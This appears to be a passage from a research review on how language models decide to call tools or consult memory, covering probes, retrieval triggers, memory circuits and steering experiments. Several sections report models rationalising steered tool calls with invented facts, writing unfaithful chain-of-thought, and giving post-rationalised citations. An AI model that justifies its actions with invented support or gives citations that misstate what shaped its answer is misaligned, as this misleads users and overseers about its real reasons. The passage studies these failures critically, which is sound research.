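In seven of the eight rows, a model that never called a tool would have scored better on this measure, partly because the measure penalizes an unneeded calculation as much as a missed search. Few users would consider them equally bad. Needing a tool, as defined here, also doesn't imply that the tool would help. A model may fail a TruthfulQA question because it repeats a popular misconception, and a web search could turn up the same misconception.

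The main type of error also varied. Qwen3-8B called the calculator too often, but on TruthfulQA it skipped needed searches more often than it made unneeded ones. Qwen3-4B did the reverse. A general tendency to overuse or underuse tools can't explain both patterns.

### Two nearly perpendicular directions

Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one, at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the question. They scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient and treated 0.4 as a decent result. The call was easy to predict at almost every layer and token. Need was fairly easy to predict on arithmetic but much harder on TruthfulQA, where far fewer combinations of layer and token reached 0.4.

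The difference also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, which was tested separately on the last five tokens. The need probe reached 0.4 at 86 per cent of the positions on arithmetic and 40 per cent on TruthfulQA, while the call probe reached it at 99 and 90 per cent.

The researchers compared the directions of the two probes' weight vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos θ = (w_need · w_call) / (|w_need| |w_call|)

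A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the Qwen models, the two directions were partly aligned in some middle layers on arithmetic. In the late layers at the last token, where the model is about to choose its first word, they were close to perpendicular. In the 70B model, the cosine at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

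Cheng and colleagues offer this as the reason models fail to turn a recognised need into a call. But the geometry may largely reflect the behaviour rather than explain it. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the four counts give a correlation of only 0.22 between needing the calculator and calling it. Probes trained on two such weakly correlated labels would probably point in different directions whatever the mechanism.

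Perpendicular directions also don't guarantee unrelated information. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a chart, yet taller people tend to be heavier. In the same way, the two probes' outputs can rise and fall together if the hidden states themselves vary along both directions at once:

covariance of the two scores = w_needᵀ Σ w_call

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This quantity can be large even when the cosine is zero.

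### From knowing to acting

To locate the errors, the researchers checked three things for each question given to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B: whether the model needed a tool, whether the need probe predicted that it did, and whether the model called one. They treated the probe's prediction, read from the last layer at the last token, as the model's internal belief. When the probe was right but the model acted against its prediction, they counted the error as a failure to turn knowledge into action. These failures were by far the largest group of errors for both models on both sets of questions.

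This result depends heavily on how accurate the probe is on questions it was not trained on. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 70 per cent of the data and do not say whether the questions they traced include that portion. For TruthfulQA, that portion is about 570 questions, while each hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labels on so few examples. If the traced questions include the training examples, the probe would look nearly perfect, and errors would be attributed to the model's action by default.

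Their repair experiment can show how much of the mismatch might come from probe errors, because it used only held-out questions. They forced the model to begin a call when the probe predicted need, and blocked the call marker when it predicted no need. The model's action then always followed the probe, so any remaining mismatch is the probe's own error. If the repair used the same probe as the tracing, wrong predictions can account for no more than that amount of the original mismatch. On arithmetic with Qwen3-8B, the mismatch was 41.6 points before the repair and 9.4 after it, so at least 32.2 points, or 77 per cent of the original mismatch, must come from questions where the probe was right.

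| Model and questions | Mismatch before | Mismatch after | Minimum share of errors where the probe was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% | 45% |

So the claim that most errors arise between the need signal and the action holds for arithmetic. It may also hold for TruthfulQA, but these figures don't show that.

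The repair is useful, but less so than a fall from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent suggests. Blocking every tool call, with no probe, would have cut Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatch to about 14.5 per cent. The probe clearly adds a lot for Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic, where never calling a tool gives a mismatch of about 41 per cent. The paper reports how often the repaired models called a tool at the right time, but not whether their answers improved.

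### Why a habit would look the same

Suppose a model calls a calculator for every sum. It gets 1,000 sums, 800 of which it could do on its own, and a probe correctly predicts whether it needs the calculator 90 per cent of the time. The 800 unneeded calls are all mismatches. The probe is right on 720 of them, so the tracing method would attribute 90 per cent of the errors to a failure to act on knowledge. But this model calls the calculator out of habit, regardless of need.

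If a model ignores need, the share of errors attributed to the last step equals the probe's accuracy on the mismatched cases. The tracing can't distinguish a model that overrides its own assessment from one that never made an assessment. The prompt scaffold's tendency to produce calls could be a habit that ignores need, and habits may also depend on the type of request. In *ASA*, Wang and colleagues found that an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model made 99.9 per cent of the needed calls for translation and 21 per cent of those for search.

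A probe can also predict failure from information that the model doesn't use to assess itself. The arithmetic problems of Cheng and colleagues range from sums like 21 + 59 to products like 867 × 671 and chains of up to 39 numbers. The model needs the length of the problem and the kind of operation to work out the answer, so its hidden state will reflect both. A probe trained on the model's failures can learn that long multiplications go wrong, even if nothing in the model links these features to its chance of success. Cheng and colleagues don't report a text-only baseline.

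They argue that the model's confidence doesn't explain the mismatch, because many errors occur where the need probe's output is close to 0 or 1. But that output measures the probe's confidence, and a probe with thousands of inputs can give extreme values regardless of how sure the model is.

Steering along the need direction would be a more direct test. Cheng and colleagues steered only along the call direction, which corrected between 66 and 100 per cent of the wrong choices. They say steering along the need direction would not be meaningful, because no output faithfully reveals what the model believes. That seems too pessimistic, since a need signal is supposed to influence the call, which is itself an output.

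The closest result is from Wang and colleagues. Adding their need vector at a strength of 1 raised the probability of tokens that indicate a tool call by an average of 5.5 percentage points, while adding a random vector lowered it by 0.2 points. So a direction built from need labels can influence calls. But those labels came from differences between datasets, so the vector may represent how much a request looks like a tool request and have little to do with the model's own limits.

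Training has not easily removed the excess calls either. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that showed it answering directly on tasks it had solved without tools and using a tool on tasks it had failed. Afterwards it made 1.00 calls per task, up from 0.94. The cause could be a strong habit of calling tools or a poor training recipe, and the paper doesn't rule out that a better recipe would work.

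### What the model says about its own need

Cheng and colleagues also asked the models directly, before they solved each problem, to say "yes" or "no" to whether they needed an external tool. On arithmetic, the Matthews correlation between these answers and actual need ranged from 0.07 to 0.23. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B said "no" to every question, although it had failed at least one of its ten attempts on 28 per cent of them. For the other three models, the correlation ranged from −0.04 to 0.19.

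These results are poor, but the models' ordinary behaviour was no better. For arithmetic, the counts give a correlation of −0.07 to 0.22 for the calls the models made without being asked. Cheng and colleagues contrast the stated answers with a stronger internal signal, but part of that difference comes from training the probe on thousands of the model's own results. When2Tool got a more useful signal by using the probability of the answer instead of the word itself, with accuracy about three points below its probe's.

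Asking also changed whether the models called a tool on between 18 and 49 per cent of arithmetic questions, compared with simply giving them the problem. Qwen3-8B changed most, and its action then disagreed with its stated answer only 2 per cent of the time. That "yes" or "no" was already in its context when it acted, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model had assessed its need correctly, or that it would have made the same choice if nobody had asked.

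## What signals precede looking something up in memory?

A lookup can be started by a controller, a program outside the model that monitors its writing and fetches a record when the model seems unsure. The agent can also choose to search its memory store and write the call itself. Researchers have built controllers since at least 2023, mostly to search document collections such as Wikipedia, and have learned a good deal about which signals are useful for triggering a lookup. There is much less evidence on the agent's own choice. The closest studies predict when an agent needs an earlier record or trace how a model chooses between ways of updating its store, but neither kind measures the agent's decision to look something up.

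### How a controller decides to search

Suppose a user asks when a bridge in a small town opened, and the model writes "The bridge opened in 1931". It gave "opened" a probability of 0.80 but "1931" only 0.22, and it spread the remaining 0.78 almost evenly over four other years.

FLARE, a method from 2023, searches when a token's probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a token such as "1931" triggers a search when its probability is lower than that. The model then regenerates its response with the retrieved text in the prompt and continues until it reaches another uncertain token or finishes (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, 2025).

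DRAGIN, from 2024, uses the entropy of the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

If the five years have probabilities of 0.22, 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.19, the entropy is 1.61, almost the maximum for five options. For a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the entropy is only 0.50. DRAGIN ignores very common words such as "in", where uncertainty rarely reflects a missing fact. According to *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), DRAGIN's uncertainty estimate also uses attention weights. DRAGIN uses attention to word the search query too, which here might contain the names of the bridge and the town.

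Both methods wait for signs that the model is uncertain. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises DRAGIN for waiting, because the search can't begin until the uncertainty has appeared in the response.

The method in *SeaKR* (2024) compares the model's hidden states across several sampled answers. If the model knows the date, the samples should agree and their states should lie close together. If it is guessing, they should scatter. One way to measure scatter is to multiply the states with one another and take the determinant of the resulting table. For two states of length 1 with a cosine similarity of c, this gives

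scatter = 1 − c²

Two states with a cosine similarity of 0.95 score about 0.10, and two with a cosine similarity of 0.20 score 0.96. The controller searches when the score exceeds a threshold.

Probing-RAG, from 2025, trains a classifier on hidden states to predict whether the model needs another document. The classifier can learn which differences between states matter, but training it requires labelled examples.

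### Elaborate triggers against plain uncertainty

Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR with simple measures, such as the average entropy of the tokens in an answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table includes only Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough, and 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model must combine several. Model calls and searches are averages per question.

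| Method | Natural Questions: correct | Model calls | Searches | 2WikiMultiHopQA: correct | Model calls | Searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never search | 44.6% | 1.0 | 0 | 31.8% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 49.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 37.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| FLARE | 45.0% | 3.1 | 2.07 | 42.4% | 3.9 | 2.85 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% | 4.5 | 2.24 | 45.6% | 5.8 | 2.92 |
| SeaKR | 40.6% | 14.6 | 1.00 | 39.8% | 12.3 | 2.44 |
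| Average entropy | 49.8% | 1.9 | 0.88 | 37.8% | 1.9 | 0.93 |

On Natural Questions, a system that used average entropy to decide when to search beat all three purpose-built methods with a fraction of the compute. But it still searched for 88 per cent of the questions, and it answered only one more question correctly than a system that always searched.

FLARE and DRAGIN did better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where they searched nearly three times per question. Their advantage probably comes from searching repeatedly rather than from detecting uncertainty. IRCoT, an older method, scored 45.4 per cent without measuring uncertainty. It keeps fetching passages until the reasoning produces an answer.

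TriviaQA gives the best evidence that a simple trigger can choose well when to search. The model answered 63.6 per cent of these questions correctly without searching and only 61.0 per cent when it always searched, so the retrieved text sometimes misled it. With a trigger based on the highest entropy in the answer, the model searched for 22 per cent of questions and answered 65.0 per cent of all questions correctly.

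Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether each method's score predicted which questions the model would get wrong without searching. SeaKR did well on questions that needed one fact and worse on those that needed several. DRAGIN did poorly on this test although it often produced good answers, so a method can improve answers without detecting what the model doesn't know.

The comparison somewhat favours the plain measures, because the researchers trained classifiers to turn these measures into search decisions and reported the best one, but kept the published methods at their original settings. That tuning may explain some of the difference.

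### Features for familiar names

Research on name recognition in models suggests one reason why hidden states contain information about missing knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) examined Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a list of features. They sorted films, cities, songs and sports players by whether the model could recall facts about them. Across all four categories, some features were active on names the model could recall facts about, and others on names it couldn't.

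These features also affected the model's behavior. When the researchers strengthened an unknown-name feature, the chat version of the model tended to decline questions about names it knew. Strengthening a known-name feature made it invent facts about names it didn't know.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that default. When they activated these features in a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model made up an answer.

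A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. A controller that searched only for unfamiliar names would skip the search here and make the same mistake.

Neither experiment gave the model a search tool, so the results explain why a model answers or declines, not why it searches. They apply even less to personal memory. If a user asks for the temperature "in my usual unit", every word is familiar, but the preference was never in the model's training data. To determine that it should check its memory store, the model has to detect that the request refers to something outside the conversation.

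### A trigger trained on hidden states

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) trains a trigger for consulting memory instead of choosing a measure of uncertainty in advance. The training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens choices that lead to better results. The trigger is a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Each time the model writes a punctuation mark, the trigger computes a probability from the hidden states so far, and the system uses that probability to sample a yes or no on whether to consult memory.

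If the result is yes, another set of added weights turns the hidden states into a short sequence of new vectors, and the model continues with these in its context. The vectors contain no readable text and draw mainly on information stored in the added weights during training. Invoking this latent memory therefore need not involve looking anything up, though the system can also include records from a text store.

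A penalty discourages the trigger from firing at every comma. Training maximises

reward − λ Σ max(0, d − p̄)

where d is 1 when the trigger fires and 0 when it doesn't, p̄ is the average firing rate in the more successful half of the runs, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each firing therefore costs λ(1 − p̄). If the successful runs fire at 30 per cent of opportunities, the cost is 0.7λ, and it falls as successful runs use memory more often.

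On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, the system raised Qwen3-8B's score from 58.9 to 90.6 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the memory system reached 85.6 per cent, so the memory system itself added about five points.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the trigger detects when memory will help. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fired most often on GSM8K, less often on science questions and least often on programming tasks. The gains followed the same order, at 19.6, 6.1 and 3.1 points. With only three datasets, the pattern could also mean that the trigger fires on text that resembles its training data, where the memory happens to be most useful. A comparison within one dataset, between problems where memory helps and problems where it doesn't, would be more convincing.

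The vectors may not work as memories either. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) tested similar vectors in models that reason about images. Changing the vectors' contents had little effect, and swapping them between examples transferred little specific information. The models kept most of the benefit specific to these vectors when they received only the markers around them. Zhang and colleagues found that removing different groups of vectors led to different kinds of error, so the contents may matter more in MemGen. But removing a vector also removes any extra computation it allows. Swapping vectors between tasks would separate the effect of their contents from the effect of that computation.

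### Predicting when an agent needs an earlier record

As an agent works on a long task, its history grows, and the system may replace older parts with a summary. The agent may later need a detail that is no longer in its prompt. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B's hidden state just before each action to predict when the agent needs to compress its history and when it needs to recall a missing detail.

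The probe data consisted of 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs on 600 questions, with all runs of a question kept in the same split. Another language model labelled the points where the agent needed to compress its history or recall something from it. The probes therefore predict that model's judgement of what the agent needed, regardless of whether the agent would have searched its memory.

The table gives the AUROC for several sources of information. An interaction block is one message from the agent and the tool results that follow it.

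| Information available | Compression | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context length, turn number and last tool used | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF), two latest blocks | 0.616 | 0.610 |
| Hidden state, instructions and task only | 0.604 | 0.717 |
| Hidden state, instructions, task and two latest blocks | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Hidden state, full history | 0.829 | 0.780 |

The hidden state clearly contains information that these simple measures miss. When similar text is available, it outperforms word counts by 0.15 to 0.16. For compression, much of the signal is that the history is long, which is already evident from its length and the turn number.

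In the row without any history, the probe sees only the instructions and task, yet it predicts recall with an AUROC of 0.717. Its lead over guessing is more than three-quarters of the full probe's. The instructions and task hardly change during a run, so they give the probe little information about when the agent needs a record. Much of the recall signal may therefore reflect whether a task tends to need old information, rather than whether the agent needs some now. Scoring the probe separately within each run would test this.

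Wang and colleagues also found that recall was easiest to predict in the middle layers, but only by 0.015, which was less than the variation between splits. The compression signal grew stronger towards the output.

Their working system, PaMER, uses only the compression signal. It reads this signal from a separate copy of Qwen3.5-9B, not from the hidden states of the agent doing the task. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, PaMER reduced token use by 73 per cent on 260 tasks, while the average score fell only from 69.9 to 69.4. This shows that an outside model can time compression usefully.

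PaMER handles recall without a probe. On later requests, it inserts the three stored summaries most similar to the task and the recent history. When the researchers turned this off in a smaller test, the score fell from 70.0 to 63.7. The summaries evidently help, but the result doesn't show whether the agent would have asked for them.

### Choosing how to update the store

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the circuits behind memory updates in mem0, a framework that calls the model for three separate operations. In Write, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In Manage, it compares each fact with similar stored records and chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing. In Read, it answers a question from retrieved records.

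Manage comes closest to a decision to write to memory. Its prompt stops just before the name of the operation, so the next token determines which operation is chosen. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B updated a record about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, which destroyed the original fact, while Qwen3-8B left the record unchanged.

The researchers used transcoders to find features that contributed to the model's output, switched off the ten most recurrent ones, and compared the effect with that of random features from the same layers:

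causal gap = |average change in p (circuit features) − average change in p (random features)|

Here p is the probability of the token that the model originally preferred.

| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

In the smallest model, ten features strongly influence the choice of operation, but the method finds no comparable features for extracting facts or answering from them. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern. At 1 billion parameters, the gap is 0.27 for choosing an operation (Manage) and 0.06 or less for the other operations. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can choose what to do with a memory before they can reliably process its contents.

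This order may partly reflect the form of the output. Manage has only four possible output words, whereas a fact or an answer can begin in many ways. In the A-MEM framework, Write produces keywords and tags in a fixed structure, and there the smallest model already showed a sizeable gap for Write too. The method also holds attention fixed, so it can miss anything the model does by changing which records it attends to.

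The framework runs these operations on a schedule, so the model never decides whether to consult the store, though it can decide to leave the store unchanged. Even with a perfect account of these circuits, we wouldn't know what makes an agent stop in the middle of a task and search its notes.

### When the agent reaches memory by a tool call

When an agent consults memory through a tool, the lookup begins with the same call marker as a web search. The tool-call vector that Gong and colleagues derived from file-writing requests also controlled calls to web search, SQL databases and email. It very likely controls memory lookups too, which would be simple to test. Self-RAG, an earlier method that *SeaKR* uses as a baseline, similarly fine-tunes a model to write a special token when it needs to retrieve something.

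Steering the agent from one memory operation to another may be harder. If the tools have names such as memory_search and memory_write, which begin the same way, an edit that affects only the first token can't choose between them. The same problem limited steering between tools whose names begin with "get".

Results on tool necessity carry over less well to memory lookups. Unlike the need for a calculator, the need for a lookup depends partly on what the memory store contains, which the model has no access to beforehand unless the prompt lists the records. A request to book "my usual hotel" shows that a record would help, but without such a list, a probe on the pre-generation state can't be used to determine whether the store contains the hotel's name.

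Writing to memory is different because the benefit comes later. An agent that fails to record a user's allergy may still complete the current task correctly, so there is no failure for a probe to predict. Hu and colleagues treat forming, revising and retrieving memories as separate operations that need not happen at the same step. A signal for one therefore can't be treated as a signal for the others.

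An agent's decision to read its memory deserves direct study, because agents sometimes get it wrong. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) describes an agent that could access its store at every reasoning step. In one condition, every miss came from the agent's policy for reading the store, not from the store itself. A useful probing study would give an agent an optional memory tool, record when the agent uses it, and include matched requests that differ in whether the store contains a relevant record.

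### Did the cited record shape the answer?

When an agent cites a record it has looked up, the record may support the statement without having produced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. They use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model answers from prior belief and then finds a document that fits. In their experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

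Suppose an agent gives a temperature in Fahrenheit and cites a note that the user prefers Fahrenheit. To test the citation, a researcher could change the note to say Celsius and run the agent again. If the agent still answers in Fahrenheit, the note probably didn't determine the unit, even though it supported the original answer.

Another test is to vary when the agent sees a memory. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) keeps the memory's text fixed and shows it only at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the agent has taken several actions. It also compares helpful memories with misleading ones and with memories from other tasks on the same website. If the agent makes the same choice before and after seeing a record, its later citation of that record is not evidence that the record affected the choice.

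A memory can also influence an answer without being cited in it. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that memories of a user's preferred outlets, Republican identity or distrust of the media shifted which news outlets six models cited, compared with an irrelevant memory about houseplants, which had no detectable effect. A reader of such an answer would see the outlets but might not see the memory that helped to select them.

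*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that an outdated memory could affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognised the newer version. If the agent then cites only the newer memory, the citation is accurate but leaves out part of what shaped the answer.

Influence can also come from several records together. In an example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent correctly answered 50 when its memory held one to eight examples of a doubling operation. With 12 or more, it doubled the number and answered 100. If there were 20 examples, deleting any one would probably change nothing, so a test that removes one record at a time would miss their combined effect.

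For these reasons, *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) gives separate scores for a memory's relevance, its influence, and whether it helped. It also distinguishes records the agent just referenced from records it acted on. A citation alone shows only that the agent referenced the record.

Hidden states may eventually provide a more direct check. Mao and colleagues gave models questions on which a retrieved record contradicted what the models had learned in training. They measured how hidden features differed between prompts with and without a memory, then steered the models by adding or subtracting that difference. In Qwen3-14B, subtracting it at a strength of 2 lowered the memory-based answer's margin by 0.84, and adding it raised the margin by 0.40. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting it lowered the margin by 0.85, but adding it didn't raise the margin. In Qwen3-4B, both lowered the margin by more than a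 point, which suggests that the steering simply disrupted the model.

Steering of this kind shows how much an answer depends on memory in general, but not which record was responsible. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies an agent that searches Wikipedia up to four times per question, where a document can contribute without containing the answer, by supplying the term that makes the next query succeed. Deleting that document from the final prompt might not change the answer, because the agent has already run the search it led to. To measure the document's influence, researchers have to remove it at the step where it first appeared and let the agent continue from there.

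## Does the reasoning written before a call decide it or justify it?

The reasoning written before a tool call can either decide the call or justify it. A model can write a plausible argument for a call that researchers forced it to make, but it can also reach a decision while writing. Researchers don't yet know how often each happens in ordinary tool use, because the main experiment on tool calls changed the reasoning and the decision at the same time.

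### Forcing a different action

Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted tool calls from pre-generation states, then used the same states to steer Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their steering vector was the difference between the average call and no-call states. They added or subtracted it at strengths of 4, 8 or 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they used 10, 20 or 30 because the model's hidden states are much larger on that benchmark.

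For each model, benchmark and direction, they tested 100 requests that they had not used to train the probe or build the vector. They tried to induce calls on requests where the model normally made none, and to suppress calls where it normally made one. The table shows the percentage of actions that changed at the low, middle and high strengths, with the models reasoning before they acted.

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
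| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10 / 26 / 49 | 16 / 38 / 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6 / 12 / 26 | 11 / 32 / 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10 / 9 / 11 | 3 / 13 / 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9 / 27 / 58 | 29 / 52 / 79 |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent, and at the highest strength the range was 11 to 79 per cent. The paper's tables give different counts for how many actions changed under the strongest suppression of Qwen3-4B on When2Call, with 49 in one table and 45 in another.

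As a control, the team steered with a direction that separates true from false in ProntoQA, a set of logic questions. Its activations were similar in size, but steering with it changed no actions in any model or benchmark. The flips therefore depend on which direction is used, though a single unrelated direction is a fairly weak control.

### Arguments for a call the model would not have made

In one case, a user told Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Normally, the model noted that this tool can't play songs and told the user so. At a strength of 12, its reasoning still mentioned the mismatch but then treated the volume tool as a way to play the song. The reasoning concluded, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100," and the model made that call.

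To find out how common such arguments were, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare each response at the highest strength with the normal one and assign the pair to one of six categories. The table combines results for both tested models and both benchmarks, and includes only cases where the action changed and the judges agreed on the category. The judges never chose the sixth category, "no meaningful difference," for these cases.

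| What the steered response did | Induced calls | Suppressed calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts, default values or user intent | 108 | 4 |
| Acknowledged a constraint, then dismissed it | 48 | 0 |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 | 23 |
| Hedged and re-evaluated much more | 0 | 29 |
| Wavered between the actions | 4 | 32 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

The result was most lopsided for Qwen3-4B on When2Call. Of the 58 induced calls on which the judges agreed, 53 were justified with invented support. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the reasoning often rationalizes the change instead of resisting it.

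Part of this result follows from how the categories work. A model usually declines to call a tool because the request lacks a detail or no tool fits. A call needs arguments, so a model that makes one anyway must invent the missing detail or ignore the mismatch, whether it decided in advance or reasoned its way there. It would be useful to compare the steered calls with wrong calls the same models make without steering. If invented support is equally common in both, it is a feature of wrong calls in general and only weak evidence of when the model decided.

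The judges also knew which response came from the steered run and what the steering was meant to do, which may have affected their choices.

The model rarely made things up when steering suppressed a call. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model wrote reasoning 2.87 times as long as its normal reasoning, dwelt on whether the tool also needed the state, and then asked the user for more information. The doubt had some basis, because the tool's description gave "New York, NY" as an example. Steering seems to have made the model give a minor consideration far more weight than usual.

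### Did the push also steer the reasoning?

Esakkiraja and colleagues derived the vector from the model's states before any reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. The vector could have changed a decision made by the end of the prompt, which the model then followed. It could have changed the reasoning, sentence by sentence, until the text supported the new action. Or it could have directly raised the score of the call marker once the reasoning ended. If it worked by changing the reasoning, then the text helped determine the call, even though the change was caused by a vector added from outside.

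The stated reasons could also be false and still faithful. If the vector raises the model's internal estimate that the volume tool suits the request, and the model then writes that the tool is suitable, it is wrong about the tool but correctly reports the altered state that led to the call.

Some of the team's own figures suggest that the vector changed the model's decisions partly through the reasoning. With reasoning on, the strongest steering suppressed 49 per cent of Qwen3-4B's calls on When2Call and induced calls on 62 per cent of the other requests. With reasoning off, those rates were 18 and 29 per cent. On BFCL, turning reasoning off lowered the suppression rate from 26 to 20 per cent and the induction rate from 53 to 27 per cent. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, the rates should have been similar with and without it. But the comparison is inconclusive, because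 reasoning also gives the vector hundreds more tokens to act on.

A better test would copy the steered reasoning into a run without the steering vector and check whether the model then makes the call. *Thought Branches* (2025) did this kind of test on ordinary questions, with a hidden hint in the prompt instead of a steering vector. Reasoning that the model had written with the hint present made it more likely to give the hinted answer even after the hint was removed. The effect built up gradually over many sentences, so the paper describes such reasoning as "nudged" by the hint.

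*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model solves simple arithmetic before or during its written working. Qwen2.5-7B was given problems such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 4, and asked for A. Before the model had written anything, probes could recover B with 99.7 per cent accuracy, but A, which takes a further step, with only 54.7 per cent. During the written working, accuracy reached 100 per cent for both.

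The researchers then replaced the states that held B with states from a problem where B = 2 + 3. In all 2,000 tests, the model's final answer matched the new value when it wrote its own working, and matched the original working when the researchers forced it to write that out. The early result for B therefore affected the final answer only through what the model wrote. Nobody has reported the same test for tool calls, where a choice between two actions may depend less on intermediate steps.

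### How close the push comes to an ordinary run

A strength of 1 would move a typical no-call state as far along the vector as a typical call state. Esakkiraja and colleagues started at 4, and at that strength they changed no more than 16 per cent of actions on When2Call. Gong and colleagues used the equivalent of strength 1 and produced a call on every coding request they tested, but their prompts were closely matched and their model answered without reasoning. At strengths of 12 or 30, the hidden state is probably outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

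Without steering, the models wrote more reasoning, on average, for requests where steering later flipped the decision than for those where it did not. This was true in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, and in seven of them the reasoning was at least 40 per cent longer. For the calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for requests that flipped and 158 for those that did not. If longer reasoning indicates a harder choice, steering mostly changed decisions that were already close.

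Two of the published examples fit this pattern. Before steering, the probe put the probability of a call at 16 per cent for the Baby Shark request and at less than one in a hundred million for a request about an application's name and version. Steering didn't change the action for the second request. The steered reasoning first named a weather tool that wasn't on the list, then went through the four tools that were and concluded that none of them would help.

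On the When2Call requests where Qwen3-4B kept its call despite suppression, its reasoning grew from an average of 208 tokens to 477. For one request, about the weather in Quintana Roo, the model reasoned at length about whether the tool accepted states or only cities, then wrote the same call as before. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports a related effect without steering, in which a model's early guess at an answer can trigger unnecessary further reasoning.

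Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the visible reasoning may have had little effect on the action in such cases. But the model may instead have used the extra text to work through and reject the doubts that steering had introduced. The lengths alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Models can also write reasoning to justify an answer when the prompt isn't designed to bias them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models on pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger ..." Models often leaned towards "yes" or "no" on a whole group of questions and wrote reasoning that supported the biased answer. According to the paper, some of this could come from recalling different facts for each version of a question, but there were several signs that models were also justifying biased answers.

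### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a similar steering experiment on questions that involved no tools, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (previously titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*). They tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks, each with two possible answers. In Gemma 2 9B, the early signal varied with the task.

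| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

A probe was worst at predicting answers in advance where reasoning improved them most. For the other four models, its AUROC on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78.

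An answer that is readable early can still change. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed no more than 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But replacing it with an argument for the wrong answer changed between 52 and 78 per cent of answers about anachronisms, even though the answer was readable early in that task.

Steering along the probe's direction changed answers more often than steering along random directions of the same length. Cox and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract that answers flipped in over 50 per cent of cases, but in the current one they write only that answers "often" flip. With two possible answers, a model reduced to guessing would also change about half of its answers, and some random directions had nearly that effect.

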